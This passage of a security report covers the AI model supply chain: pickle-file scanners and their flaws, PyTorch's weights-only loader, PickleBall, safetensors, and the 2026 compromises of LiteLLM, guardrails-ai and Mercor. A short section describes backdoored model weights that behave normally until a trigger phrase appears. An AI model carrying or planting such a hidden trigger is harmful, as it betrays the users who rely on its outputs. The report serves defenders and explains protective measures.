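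Hugging Face's warnings on popular model files are hard to act on. Qin and colleagues collected scan results for 8,859 pickle-based files in recent, widely downloaded repositories, of which Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models made with the Ultralytics library. Users who avoided every file with a warning would have given up about a third of the total, and those who saw so many harmless warnings might well start to ignore them.

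### Flaws in the scanners themselves

Scanners can also have flaws that let malicious files through. PickleScan's maintainers were told of several serious flaws on 29 June 2025 and fixed them on 2 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*. JFrog advised users to update to the fixed version, 0.0.31, switch to safetensors and not rely on a single scanner.

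Two weeks after that repair, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reported that Hugging Face's scanners had not detected a malicious pickle file that the security company uploaded to a test repository on the site. Trail of Bits develops Fickling, so it had a commercial reason to point out other scanners' weaknesses, but the test supports its claim.

In its 2026 *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*, AhnLab told users to install version 1.0.4, which fixes another flaw of this type. That October, Qin and colleagues described a further blind spot. ModelScan fully analysed both of their demonstration files and found no problems.

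A scan result is therefore only as reliable as the scanner's list and code on the day of the scan. An organisation that runs its own scanner has to keep it up to date, just as it would antivirus software.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader checks functions against an allowlist while it loads a model file. If the file refers to a function that is not on the list, the loader stops with an error before the function can run. A scanner may read the file differently from the program that later loads it, and checking during loading avoids this weakness. Because the loader blocks any function not on the list, its developers do not have to predict which functions attackers will use.

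PyTorch introduced such a loader, called weights-only mode, in 2022. It permits only the small set of functions needed to rebuild plain weights. Users had to turn it on themselves for years, until it became the default in version 2.6. PyTorch called the change an important security improvement and warned that it would break existing programs.

*BC-Breaking Change*, a notice on PyTorch's forum by the developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an attack at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, to explain why the old default was dangerous. An intern there sabotaged the training of large models, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the files that save a model's progress during training. Colleagues share such files and have good reason to trust them, and a public hub's scanner never checks them.

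Under the new default, files that contain only weights load as before. Files that store a whole model object fail, and PyTorch had already advised against saving models that way. Files with other kinds of data, such as NumPy arrays, may fail until the user adds the missing classes to the allowlist, using the instructions in the error message. Users can also turn the protection off with a single setting.

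Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that weights-only mode would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Many of the blocked functions came from major libraries, including NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

Some libraries avoid the errors by switching the protection off for their users. For example, the text analysis library flair disables weights-only mode in its loading command because its models need functions that PyTorch does not permit in that mode. Kellas and colleagues examined a flair model with more than a million downloads, in which Hugging Face's scan had marked some imports as suspicious. They confirmed that the model was harmless only after reviewing its operations and the library's source code, which few users would do. Someone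 who updates PyTorch and relies on the new default for protection may therefore still be loading files without restriction through another library.

Weights-only mode has also been vulnerable. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) describes CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that allowed a malicious file to run code even with the mode on. It affected every version up to 2.5.1, so users who had turned the mode on in those versions were less safe than they believed. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the mode the default.

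*CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a second flaw. A specially made file could corrupt memory during weights-only loading and might then run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, so people who stopped updating at 2.6 remain exposed. Both flaws show that the protection depends on the loader's code as well as its allowlist, though neither undermines the idea of an allowlist.

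### PickleBall

PyTorch uses the same list for every model, so it blocks harmless models from libraries with unusual needs. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library.

The user first states which type of model the file should contain, such as flair's model for labelling words. PickleBall starts from that type's definition in the library's source code and identifies the objects such a model contains, then what those objects contain, until it finds nothing new. It produces a list of functions and classes that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. For flair, the lists had 1,186 and 62 entries.

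During loading, PickleBall replaces Python's usual pickle reader and enforces both lists. If a file contains an import that is not allowed, PickleBall substitutes an inert stand-in and continues, raising an error only if the program later tries to use the stand-in. This lets it load the many models that contain leftover training details not needed to run them.

PickleBall stopped all 84 files that the researchers had classed as malicious. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models correctly and refused 51 (20.2%). The weights-only mode also stopped all 84 malicious files but refused 95 harmless models, which were all the models from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models.

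PickleBall refused to load 51 models, and 44 of them were YOLO models, mainly because these models refer to the same function by different names in different places, so the names in the file did not match those on the list. More engineering could probably solve this, but YOLO models are very popular, and the version that failed most often had 38.4 million downloads a month.

The table compares each method's results on the collection of 252 harmless and 84 supposedly malicious models. The figures for PickleScan and for Ali and Case's system come from Ali and Case, and the rest come from Kellas and colleagues. ModelTracer, like Ali and Case's system, monitors a model while it loads.

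| Method | Type | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | Scanner that reads the file | 16 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the file | 0 | 40 |
| Ali and Case's system | Scanner that runs the file | 0 | 37 |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 95 | 0 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 | 0 |

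One of the 84 files was not malicious. Qin and colleagues ran it in isolation and found that it behaved normally, and Ali and Case also call it mislabelled. The scanners' miss counts are therefore probably one too high, and the loaders' successes include a harmless file.

A user whose scanner misses a malicious model gets no warning, while one whose loader refuses a harmless model knows at once that something is wrong and can look for another version. But refusals also tempt people to switch the protection off, as flair's developers did.

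PickleBall slowed loading by about 2%. Making the lists for a library took a median of 14 seconds and is needed only when the library changes. But five of the 16 libraries tested needed manual changes to their source code before the analysis would work. PickleBall's protection also depends on the library itself being safe, so it would not help against a hijacked release of flair. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that used only permitted functions, but could not rule one out.

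### The safetensors format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The header describes each tensor, or array of numbers, in the file. For example, an entry might list an array called "embeddings" with 10 rows and 100 columns, and give the positions in the file where its numbers begin and end. The numbers themselves come after the header.

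The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so scanners have no function calls to look for and loaders have none to block. A program only has to check that the header makes sense and copy the numbers into memory. It can also load some of the arrays without reading the rest. Speed has been one of the format's attractions, and in 2023 its backers said files loaded about 100 times faster on a CPU than files in PyTorch's format.

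A flaw in the software that reads safetensors files could still let an attacker in. Hugging Face and two AI developers, EleutherAI and Stability AI, therefore commissioned an audit from Trail of Bits before making safetensors a default. Two consultants did the work in one week in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity.

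The most notable problem was that the library accepted files with extra data after the last array, so two programs could have read the same file as different models. The auditors also criticised the format's loose specification and the lack of tests with hostile files, but rated the library's handling of memory as strong. They also found that the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code, because it has to open the original pickle file to convert it.

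EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and that the developers fixed the extra-data problem. It also acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The review took only two person-weeks, but the library is small and does little, so it is much easier to check than a pickle reader. The audit covered only Hugging Face's library, so other programs that read the format need their own checks.

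Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single company controls it. Since version 2.13, released in July, PyTorch's standard loading command has read safetensors files directly, without a separate library, according to PyTorch (2026).

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 98.7% of repositories kept their original PyTorch files after switching to safetensors, and that Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool made 95.7% of the switches. A program that requests the old file by name, or is too old to support safetensors, will still load the pickle file even if the repository also has a safetensors copy.

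Safetensors also covers only the weights, not any custom Python code or chat template that comes with them.

### What the weights have learned

None of these defences checks how the model behaves when it runs. An attacker can alter a model's weights, or train it on chosen examples, to create a backdoor, which means the model works normally until it receives a particular input and then does what the attacker wants. For example, a model that screens email could be trained to approve any message containing a certain phrase.

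Such a model can be a valid safetensors file. Its weights are ordinary numbers, and the harm comes from the answers they produce, so checks on imports or file structure would not find it. Kellas and colleagues treat altered weights as a separate threat that needs its own defences. A signature on the file would show who published the weights, but not what the model had learned.

### Models that still need pickle

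People who work with older or unusual models reply that they can't simply give up pickle. Hugging Face acknowledges in its guide to pickle scanning that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon". Unlike safetensors, pickle can save a custom model structure or the state of an unfinished training run. Converting a model can also cause compatibility problems, and the publisher of an old model may have no reason to convert it.

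In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face existed only in pickle format, as did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Kellas and colleagues expect pickle, safetensors and GGUF all to remain in use because each suits different needs.

The argument is weaker for new models. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had included a pickle file of training settings. Running the model does not require that file, and the publisher could have saved the settings as text.

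For a model available only as a pickle file, the simplest protection is an up-to-date version of PyTorch with weights-only mode on, which will load most such models. If PyTorch refuses to load the file, the error message shows which item isn't permitted. The user can permit that one item, but has to judge alone whether it is safe. Turning weights-only mode off is far riskier and makes sense only for a file from a trusted source or on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

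## What is lost when a red-team or AI security tool is compromised?

A red-team tool attacks an AI system on behalf of the system's owner, so it needs access that most developer tools do not. It usually needs a credential to reach the system it tests. Many of these tools also use one commercial AI model to write the attacks and another to grade the results, and each requires an API key. Malicious code in the tool, or in any package it depends on, can read all of these keys and the other credentials on the machine.

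### What red-team tools hold

Suppose a bank tests its customer service chatbot with a red-team tool. The tool uses a commercial model to write a message that might trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's details. It sends the message to the chatbot and passes the reply to a grading model to check whether the attack worked. If the attack failed, the commercial model uses the reply to write another message. With 500 attacks and up to five attempts at each, the tool can make 7,500 calls, 2,500 to each of the three systems. The tool's API keys need usage limits high enough for that traffic, and a thief who takes the keys gets the same limits.

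The test also leaves a record of the messages, replies and grades, so anyone who steals it can see which attacks work on the bank's chatbot. The bank can cancel a stolen key in minutes, but a stolen record stays useful to an attacker until the bank has fixed every weakness it reveals.

Some tools don't need separate keys for the target, attacker and judge models. NVIDIA's garak mostly sends prepared attack prompts and can judge many replies by fixed rules, so it may need only a key for the target. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one model as the attacker and another as the judge, and it saves the conversations in a database. Promptfoo, a testing tool that developers often run from the command line, also uses models to write attacks and grade replies.

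Many teams run these tools in a build pipeline to test each new version of their product. The pipeline may also hold publishing tokens and cloud credentials. LiteLLM lost its publishing token in March 2026 because its pipeline ran the Trivy scanner in the same environment. Trend Micro, a security company, considers compromised security scanners especially dangerous because scanners need to read the environment variables, configuration files and memory of the machines they check.

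A red-team tool tests a running system from outside by sending it messages, so it does not need to read the system's source code or cloud settings. If it has access to a publishing token, that is usually for convenience. How much an attacker gains by compromising the tool therefore depends heavily on where its owner runs it and which keys it shares with other software.

### Giskard's exposure to the LiteLLM attack

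Giskard makes software that tests AI systems for weaknesses and publishes part of it as open source. On 25 March 2026, a day after the malicious LiteLLM releases, it warned its open source users that they might have installed one as a transitive dependency. Anyone who installed or upgraded between about 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March could have been affected, according to *LiteLLM supply chain compromise* (Dora and Berenstein, 2026). LiteLLM could have been installed with giskard-agents, giskard-checks or the optional language model features of the main giskard package.

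Giskard's commercial customers were not affected, because the company's own services used a fixed version of LiteLLM that the attackers had not touched. Giskard did not estimate how many open source users received the malicious code.

Anyone who installed these packages that day was probably about to run a test, so they likely had model API keys on the machine. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the malicious code read the environment variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys (cited in The Hacker News, 2026).

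Giskard already used trusted publishing, fixed the versions of its dependencies, and separated the steps of its pipeline. Dora and Berenstein argued that Giskard could not have lost a publishing token the way LiteLLM did. But they conceded that a similar attack might still have exposed other credentials, and they planned to check whether each secret in their pipelines was necessary.

Other AI tools also brought in LiteLLM as a dependency. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists MLflow, an experiment tracker, and Arize Phoenix, a program for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, among them.

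### The malicious guardrails-ai release

Guardrails AI makes guardrails-ai, an open source library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. At about 18:00 Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI (CVE-2026-45758). OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) reports that researchers identified the version within about two hours and that PyPI quarantined the project. The entry does not explain how the attacker got publishing access.

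Guardrails AI reported that its servers had received no requests from the malicious version, and that it had found no sign in its logs of anyone taking user data through its systems. People who installed the package may still have had data stolen, because malicious code normally sends what it steals to the attacker's server, which Guardrails AI cannot see.

The company gave users more cautious advice, telling anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential on it and check their GitHub account for automated jobs and repositories they did not recognise.

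Guardrails AI also announced that it would cancel all API keys for two of its own services at 14:00 Pacific time on 13 May. One was Snowglobe, which tests AI applications by simulating their users. Cancelling every key protects customers who never read the warning, but those who have not replaced theirs in time lose service. The deadline left a thief about 44 hours after the malicious release to use a stolen key.

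In both the Giskard and guardrails-ai cases, the attacker reached people who were trying to make an AI system safer, but neither attack hijacked a red-team tool's own package. Guardrails-ai is a protective library, and Giskard's users were at risk from a dependency. SOCRadar lists seven projects that TeamPCP, the group that many reports blame for the March attacks, had affected by August 2026. None of them is a red-team tool, but the list covers only one group, so it does not rule out such an attack by another.

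### The credentials stolen in March 2026

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK published a searchable list of organisations whose credentials the March attackers might hold. Its headline figures were more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. Other security companies soon published their own counts.

| Source | Organisations | What else it counted |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | About 434,000 captured files |
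| Hudson Rock | 2,488 company domains | 433,909 files, of which it matched 118,829 to a domain |
| SOCRadar | 2,188 | 2,085 organisations whose data the attackers collected before 24 March |
| StepSecurity | 2,186 | 78,330 distinct secrets |

Hudson Rock's figures come from InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, and StepSecurity's come from Kurmi (2026), *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*. The counts agree well, but they are not four independent confirmations. StepSecurity analysed the data that CloudSEK published, and SOCRadar has nearly the same number of records. Hudson Rock obtained the raw files separately, but they are almost certainly the same collection, since its total is within a few hundred of CloudSEK's.

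CloudSEK described the 434,000 figure as a number of pipelines, but it told The Hacker News that it had counted captured files and transfers of stolen data. One file corresponds to roughly one run of a job, so a pipeline that ran fifty times could account for fifty files.

An organisation's presence on the list does not prove a break-in. CloudSEK matched files to organisations mainly by machine names and developers' email domains, and The Hacker News stressed that the totals are "not a victim count". Volkswagen, for example, appears with 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. CloudSEK would not say whether any listed organisation had disputed its inclusion.

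Matching by email address can also point to the wrong company. InfoStealers describes files in which a developer's address belonged to the radio company SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the pipeline belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many files contain working passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner. Hudson Rock could match only about 27% of the files to a company, so some organisations that lost credentials do not appear on any list.

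### How much of the theft came through LiteLLM

Most of the data in what news reports generally called the LiteLLM breach came from an earlier stage of the campaign. SOCRadar looked at when the attackers collected each organisation's data. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out and nearly five days before the first malicious LiteLLM release. By the time of that LiteLLM release, the attackers had collected data from 95% of the organisations.

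Only 103 of the 2,188 organisations first appear on or after 24 March. The LiteLLM compromise may have affected more than 103, because organisations that had already lost data through Trivy could have lost more through LiteLLM. The collection also consists mainly of files from build pipelines and may contain few from developers' own computers. SecurityWeek later updated its article *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* to say that most of the organisations had probably been hit through Trivy.

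The correction makes the case more worrying for AI security tools, because a vulnerability scanner seems to have caused most of the known exposure.

Estimates of the volume of data differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Hudson Rock's archive is 153 gigabytes, and SOCRadar saw a seller on the messaging service Telegram advertise a bundle of about the same size. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) also cites a claim of 195 terabytes. The smaller figure is better supported, because researchers have opened the archive and counted its files.

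Model API keys were a small part of what the attackers took. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, about 7% of the total. It found Amazon cloud keys from 321 organisations, and private keys, which can unlock servers or sign software, from 481. The malicious code took whatever it could read, and pipelines hold more ordinary credentials than AI ones.

### What the thieves did with the credentials

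*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that by 1 April attackers were already using the stolen access to explore victims' cloud accounts. The Hacker News lists three organisations where the campaign led to a confirmed break-in: Checkmarx, a security company; the European Commission; and Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. Attackers used credentials from the Trivy theft to enter Checkmarx's GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. The European Union's cybersecurity team concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had also let someone into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

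In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. SOCRadar links the data to the operators of Vect, a ransomware program that locks victims' files until they pay. It notes that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one Vect attack that used credentials from the campaign.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help improve AI models. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts on 25 June, says that malware in LiteLLM let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. The notice calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, which describes Trivy better. It does not identify the stolen credential that gave the intruder access.

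The firmest figure for the number of people affected is 21,677, from the State of Indiana's (2026) list of reported breaches. That is about 0.4% of Mercor's nearly five million experts, though Mercor (2026) described those affected only as "a very limited subset". ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reported an early lawsuit's estimate of more than 40,000, before Mercor had finished its investigation.

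The amount of data is less certain. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to hold hundreds of gigabytes, while Fortune reports a claim of up to four terabytes. Mercor has not confirmed either figure. Fortune also mentions unconfirmed reports that the intruder took customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Mercor replied in June that the effect on customers was very limited because many of them work on their own platforms.

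Mercor said that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", but Meta stopped working with the company after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor also faces several lawsuits and denies their allegations. Investors seem to have been less troubled. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor was in talks that would double its value.

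Mercor's known losses were personal data and a major customer. Strict spending limits on all its model API keys would not have reduced these losses.

### How thieves use and profit from model API keys

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge for each token of text, and they bill the account that owns the API key, no matter who sends the request. Someone who steals the key can therefore run up charges from any computer or sell the access to others, often below the normal price. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

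A stolen cloud login may give a thief access to AI models without a model API key, because large cloud providers sell that access through their ordinary accounts. Within about four and a half hours of the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the intruder was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). A spending limit on an OpenAI key would not stop charges to an Amazon account.

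Besides running up charges, an attacker with a stolen key may be able to access files or saved conversations in the account, depending on the provider and the key's permissions. CloudSEK lists the exposure of prompts and data alongside fraudulent charges.

Misuse of a red-team tool's key may be harder to notice than misuse of other keys. The tool normally sends many hostile prompts at odd hours, so a criminal's requests for harmful material made with its key may look like the tool's own traffic. If the provider suspends the account in response, every application that shares the account stops working too.

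The analyses of the March theft count the exposed keys but do not report the charges that thieves ran up with them.

### A worked example of spending caps and short key lifetimes

The loss from a stolen key depends on how fast the thief spends, how long the key keeps working and how much the provider allows. The most a thief can spend is the smaller of two amounts:

- the thief's spending per hour, multiplied by the hours the key still works
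- the spending cap, multiplied by the number of cap periods in that time

To illustrate each limit with invented figures, suppose the bank's nightly red-team test costs $40 in model charges. A thief steals the key and can spend $500 an hour by reselling access. Unless the key expires first, the bank notices after five days (120 hours) and cancels it.

| Type of key | How long it works after the theft | Most the thief can spend |
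|---|---|---|
| Shared with other applications, no cap | 120 hours | $60,000 |
| Shared with other applications, $20,000 cap per month | 120 hours | $20,000 |
| Separate, $50 cap in any 24 hours | 120 hours | $250 |
| Separate, no cap, expires after two hours | Up to 2 hours | $1,000 |
| Separate, $50 cap in total, expires after two hours | Up to 2 hours | $50 |

The shared key needs a high cap because all of the bank's applications depend on it, and those applications stop working if the thief reaches the cap. A separate key has to cover only the test, so the bank can set its cap just above the test's normal cost. If the thief uses up the $50, the next test also fails, which may alert the bank sooner than the invoice would.

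If a key has a short lifetime but no spending cap, a thief can still spend $1,000 before it expires. The short lifetime helps because the key stops working even if nobody notices the theft. Expiry also ends the thief's access to any files or conversations the key can open, which a spending cap does not protect.

The $50 limit applies to each stolen key. If the bank's tool uses separate keys for the chatbot, the attacking model and the grading model, one infected run can cost up to $150. If the pipeline creates new keys every night but keeps installing the same malicious package, the thief gets each new set. The loss could reach $750 over five nights, and the theft continues until the bank removes the package.

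The loss also depends on the exact terms of the provider's limit. Some limits only trigger a warning and let charges continue. If a daily cap resets at midnight, 120 hours can span six calendar days, which raises the third row from $250 to $300. If the provider records spending an hour late, a thief could spend about $500 before a $50 cap took effect.

An AI gateway such as LiteLLM can issue its own keys with budgets and expiry dates. This is convenient for a team with many tools, since staff never handle the providers' keys. But the gateway holds those keys, and an attacker who compromises it can use them directly, bypassing the gateway's budgets. The team would also need spending limits at the provider.

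### Isolated machines and restricted networks

Spending caps do not protect cloud credentials, publishing tokens or the record of weaknesses. The simplest way to protect them is to run the red-team tool on a machine that does not hold them, ideally a temporary one that the team deletes after each test.

Besides removing saved passwords from such a machine, the team has to make sure that the machine itself has no permissions in the cloud account. Rented cloud machines can often request credentials from the cloud provider without storing any, and the March malware made such requests, according to CloudSEK. A container in a shared Kubernetes cluster can also provide poor isolation. SOCRadar reports that, where the malware found a suitable token, it read secrets from the whole cluster and tried to start programs with special privileges on every server in it.

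The tool still needs its own keys, so the team can also restrict where the machine may connect. This works well for a red-team tool because it needs to reach few destinations, mainly the system under test and one or two model providers. The team can install the packages from PyPI in an earlier step that holds no keys. Malicious code that runs during installation then has no keys to steal, and code that runs during the test has no obvious place to send them.

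Kurmi argues that restricting outbound connections would have stopped the data theft in every attack of the TeamPCP campaign. StepSecurity, which published the analysis, sells a product that restricts such connections. The company reports that its product flagged the connection to the attackers' server when the malicious Trivy code first ran in projects it monitors.

Limiting the pipeline's network access to approved destinations would probably not have been enough to stop the theft. CloudSEK reports that when the malware could not reach its usual server, it created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there. Pipelines that run on GitHub normally have to connect to it, so a list of approved destinations would probably include it. The limits would still have blocked uploads to the malware's own server, and a GitHub token that could not create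 repositories would have blocked the uploads to GitHub. Mercor tightened its network controls after its breach.

Test results need separate protection. The attackers in March mainly took credentials, but the fake torchtriton package of 2022 copied small files from users' home folders, which could easily contain red-team reports. A team can send each report to storage that the tool can write to but not read. Malicious code that arrives later can then steal the current test's results but not earlier ones.

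### Revoking stolen credentials

When a team learns that it has installed a malicious package, it has to cancel the credentials that the package could read. Many organisations are slow to do this or never do. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a report by the security company GitGuardian, found that 64% of the credentials it covered from 2022 leaks still worked when retested in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. TechRadar (2026) reported that some of the credentials stolen in the March theft still worked almost five months later.

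CloudSEK and LiteLLM advise organisations to replace credentials without waiting for proof of misuse. A thief can copy a key without leaving a trace, so an organisation that waits for evidence may find it only after the damage is done. Replacing a credential takes some staff time and may cause a short interruption.

Credential replacement has to cover everything the malicious code could read. Replacing only the model API keys after an attack on an AI tool would leave any stolen cloud keys and repository tokens working. In SOCRadar's records of the March theft, Amazon cloud keys, GitLab tokens and GitHub tokens each came from more organisations than OpenAI keys did. Creating a new key is also not enough if the old one still works, and Trivy's incomplete credential replacement shows how much harm a few missed credentials can cause.

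The October intruder was testing stolen logins within hours. Cancelling keys after two days, as Guardrails AI planned, may therefore be too late to prevent misuse, though it still limits how long the misuse lasts. Keys that expire automatically protect a team even before it learns of the theft.

Deleting a leaked key from public view does not disable it. In May 2026 LiteLLM accidentally published the master key for an internal tool. According to Martin, the company noticed the leak and removed the file but did not revoke the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the malicious October release to that key.

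## Does trusted publishing stop package takeovers?

LiteLLM had already adopted trusted publishing, the upload method PyPI recommends, when an attacker took over the project for the second time, in October 2026. In March, attackers had uploaded malicious releases with a stolen publishing token. In October, the attacker did not need a token because they controlled LiteLLM's release pipeline and could publish through it.

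### Uploading without a stored token

A maintainer sets up trusted publishing once. Each release then follows the same steps.

1. In the project's settings on PyPI, the maintainer names the pipeline that may publish the package. On GitHub, this means a particular repository and the file in it that defines the pipeline. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) gives the example of a file called release.yml in a repository called example.
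2. When a release starts, GitHub gives the running pipeline a signed statement of its identity, which includes the repository and the pipeline file.
3. The pipeline sends this statement to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with those the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a credential that can upload only to that project and expires within minutes.
5. The pipeline uploads the files with this credential.

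With trusted publishing, nobody has to store or copy a secret. PyPI points out that a thief who copied a short-lived credential would have to use it immediately, whereas the March attackers published with LiteLLM's token up to five days after stealing it.

Malicious code already running inside the pipeline could still take over a package, so projects that use trusted publishing also need to keep scanning separate from publishing.

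### What the project relies on instead

PyPI checks which pipeline is uploading, but it doesn't check whether the pipeline built the right code. Anyone who can change the pipeline, the code it builds or the tools it runs can therefore publish a release. The project depends on the people with access to its repository, the administrators who set the repository's rules, and GitHub.

Most of this dependence predates trusted publishing. If a project kept a PyPI token in its GitHub pipeline, an administrator of the repository could already publish anything through it. Switching to trusted publishing removes the token and adds little new risk. The change is greater for a maintainer who used to upload releases by hand from a laptop, because someone who broke into the GitHub repository would still have needed the maintainer's PyPI credential to publish a release.

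A project that switches to trusted publishing also has to revoke its old API tokens. Otherwise, an attacker who steals one can still publish releases, as happened at Ultralytics in December 2024.

Trusted publishing adds a dependence on how the package index identifies repositories. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in npm's version of trusted publishing. npm identified repositories by name instead of by the permanent number GitHub assigns to each. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could take over the old name and gain the right to publish the package. The finding concerned npm's own system, not PyPI's.

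PyPI also limits what an attacker who controls a pipeline can do. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (PyPI, 2026) explains that this stops attackers with a stolen token or a compromised pipeline from adding a malicious file to an old, stable version. PyPI knew of no attack that had done so. An attacker now has to publish a new version or use a very recent one, so people who stay on an older version are safer.

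### How many projects use it

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. About 45,000 projects had set it up by November 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). The number had passed 50,000 by the end of that year, the latest total PyPI has published.

The share of files uploaded to PyPI through trusted publishing has also grown, from about 10% of 241,000 files in February 2024 to more than 25% of 377,000 in October 2025. For 2025 as a whole, PyPI (2025) reports a share of more than 20%.

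Nearly three quarters of the files uploaded in October 2025 therefore still relied on older credentials. The share of packages that do may differ, because a project often uploads a separate file for each type of computer. The malicious LiteLLM release had seven wheels. PyPI's figures also don't show how many of the 50,000 projects have cancelled their old tokens. An uncancelled token was the gap in Ultralytics' defences.

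Some projects cannot easily switch to trusted publishing because PyPI does not support their build service. In June 2026, PyPI accepted trusted uploads from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, according to *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026). Support for CircleCI was still under review. LiteLLM used CircleCI when attackers stole its token in March, so it would have had to move its releases to a supported service first.

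Trusted publishing has spread beyond Python, and Larson lists five other package indexes that support it, including npm and the main indexes for Rust and Ruby. The abstract of a July talk at EuroPython, *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), calls it the default answer to package index security and asks whether it delivers the benefits people expected. LiteLLM's experience three months later partly answers that question.

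### LiteLLM's changes after March

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean PyTorch users, lists the main changes LiteLLM made to its release process after the March attack. The company moved releases to a separate repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its container images. It also locked its version labels on Docker Hub, a public site for container images, so that nobody could point an existing label at a different image.

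All of these defences were in place on 21 October, when the attack succeeded.

LiteLLM's first explanations of the attack were partly wrong. On the day of the attack, the company believed that the attacker had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. It also told reporters that the attacker had used three engineers' accounts. On 23 October, the company replaced these with a final explanation written by Wang and LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen.

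### From a leaked key to an owner's account

The final account starts with the master key that LiteLLM leaked on 27 May. Staff had listed it for cancellation but never cancelled it. The key gave access to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to code on GitHub.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to get into the platform. The platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes. A token for a separate account with few rights would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given it the token of the person who owned the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker copied this token and gained an owner's control over all the company's repositories.

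The attacker then used the company's pipelines to collect more credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) places this between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC on the same day. The attacker ran jobs in two repositories to send out the secrets stored there, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes. The stolen secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and credentials for other internal systems, where the attacker mainly looked for model API keys.

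Eleven days passed before the malicious release. If LiteLLM noticed anything unusual in that time, its account doesn't mention it.

### The release of 21 October

The attacker first proposed a change to the release repository that would have made the pipeline fetch its code from somewhere else. The repository had strict rules about who could approve changes, and the attacker could not get the proposal approved. So they used the owner's token to turn off the rules and made the change directly.

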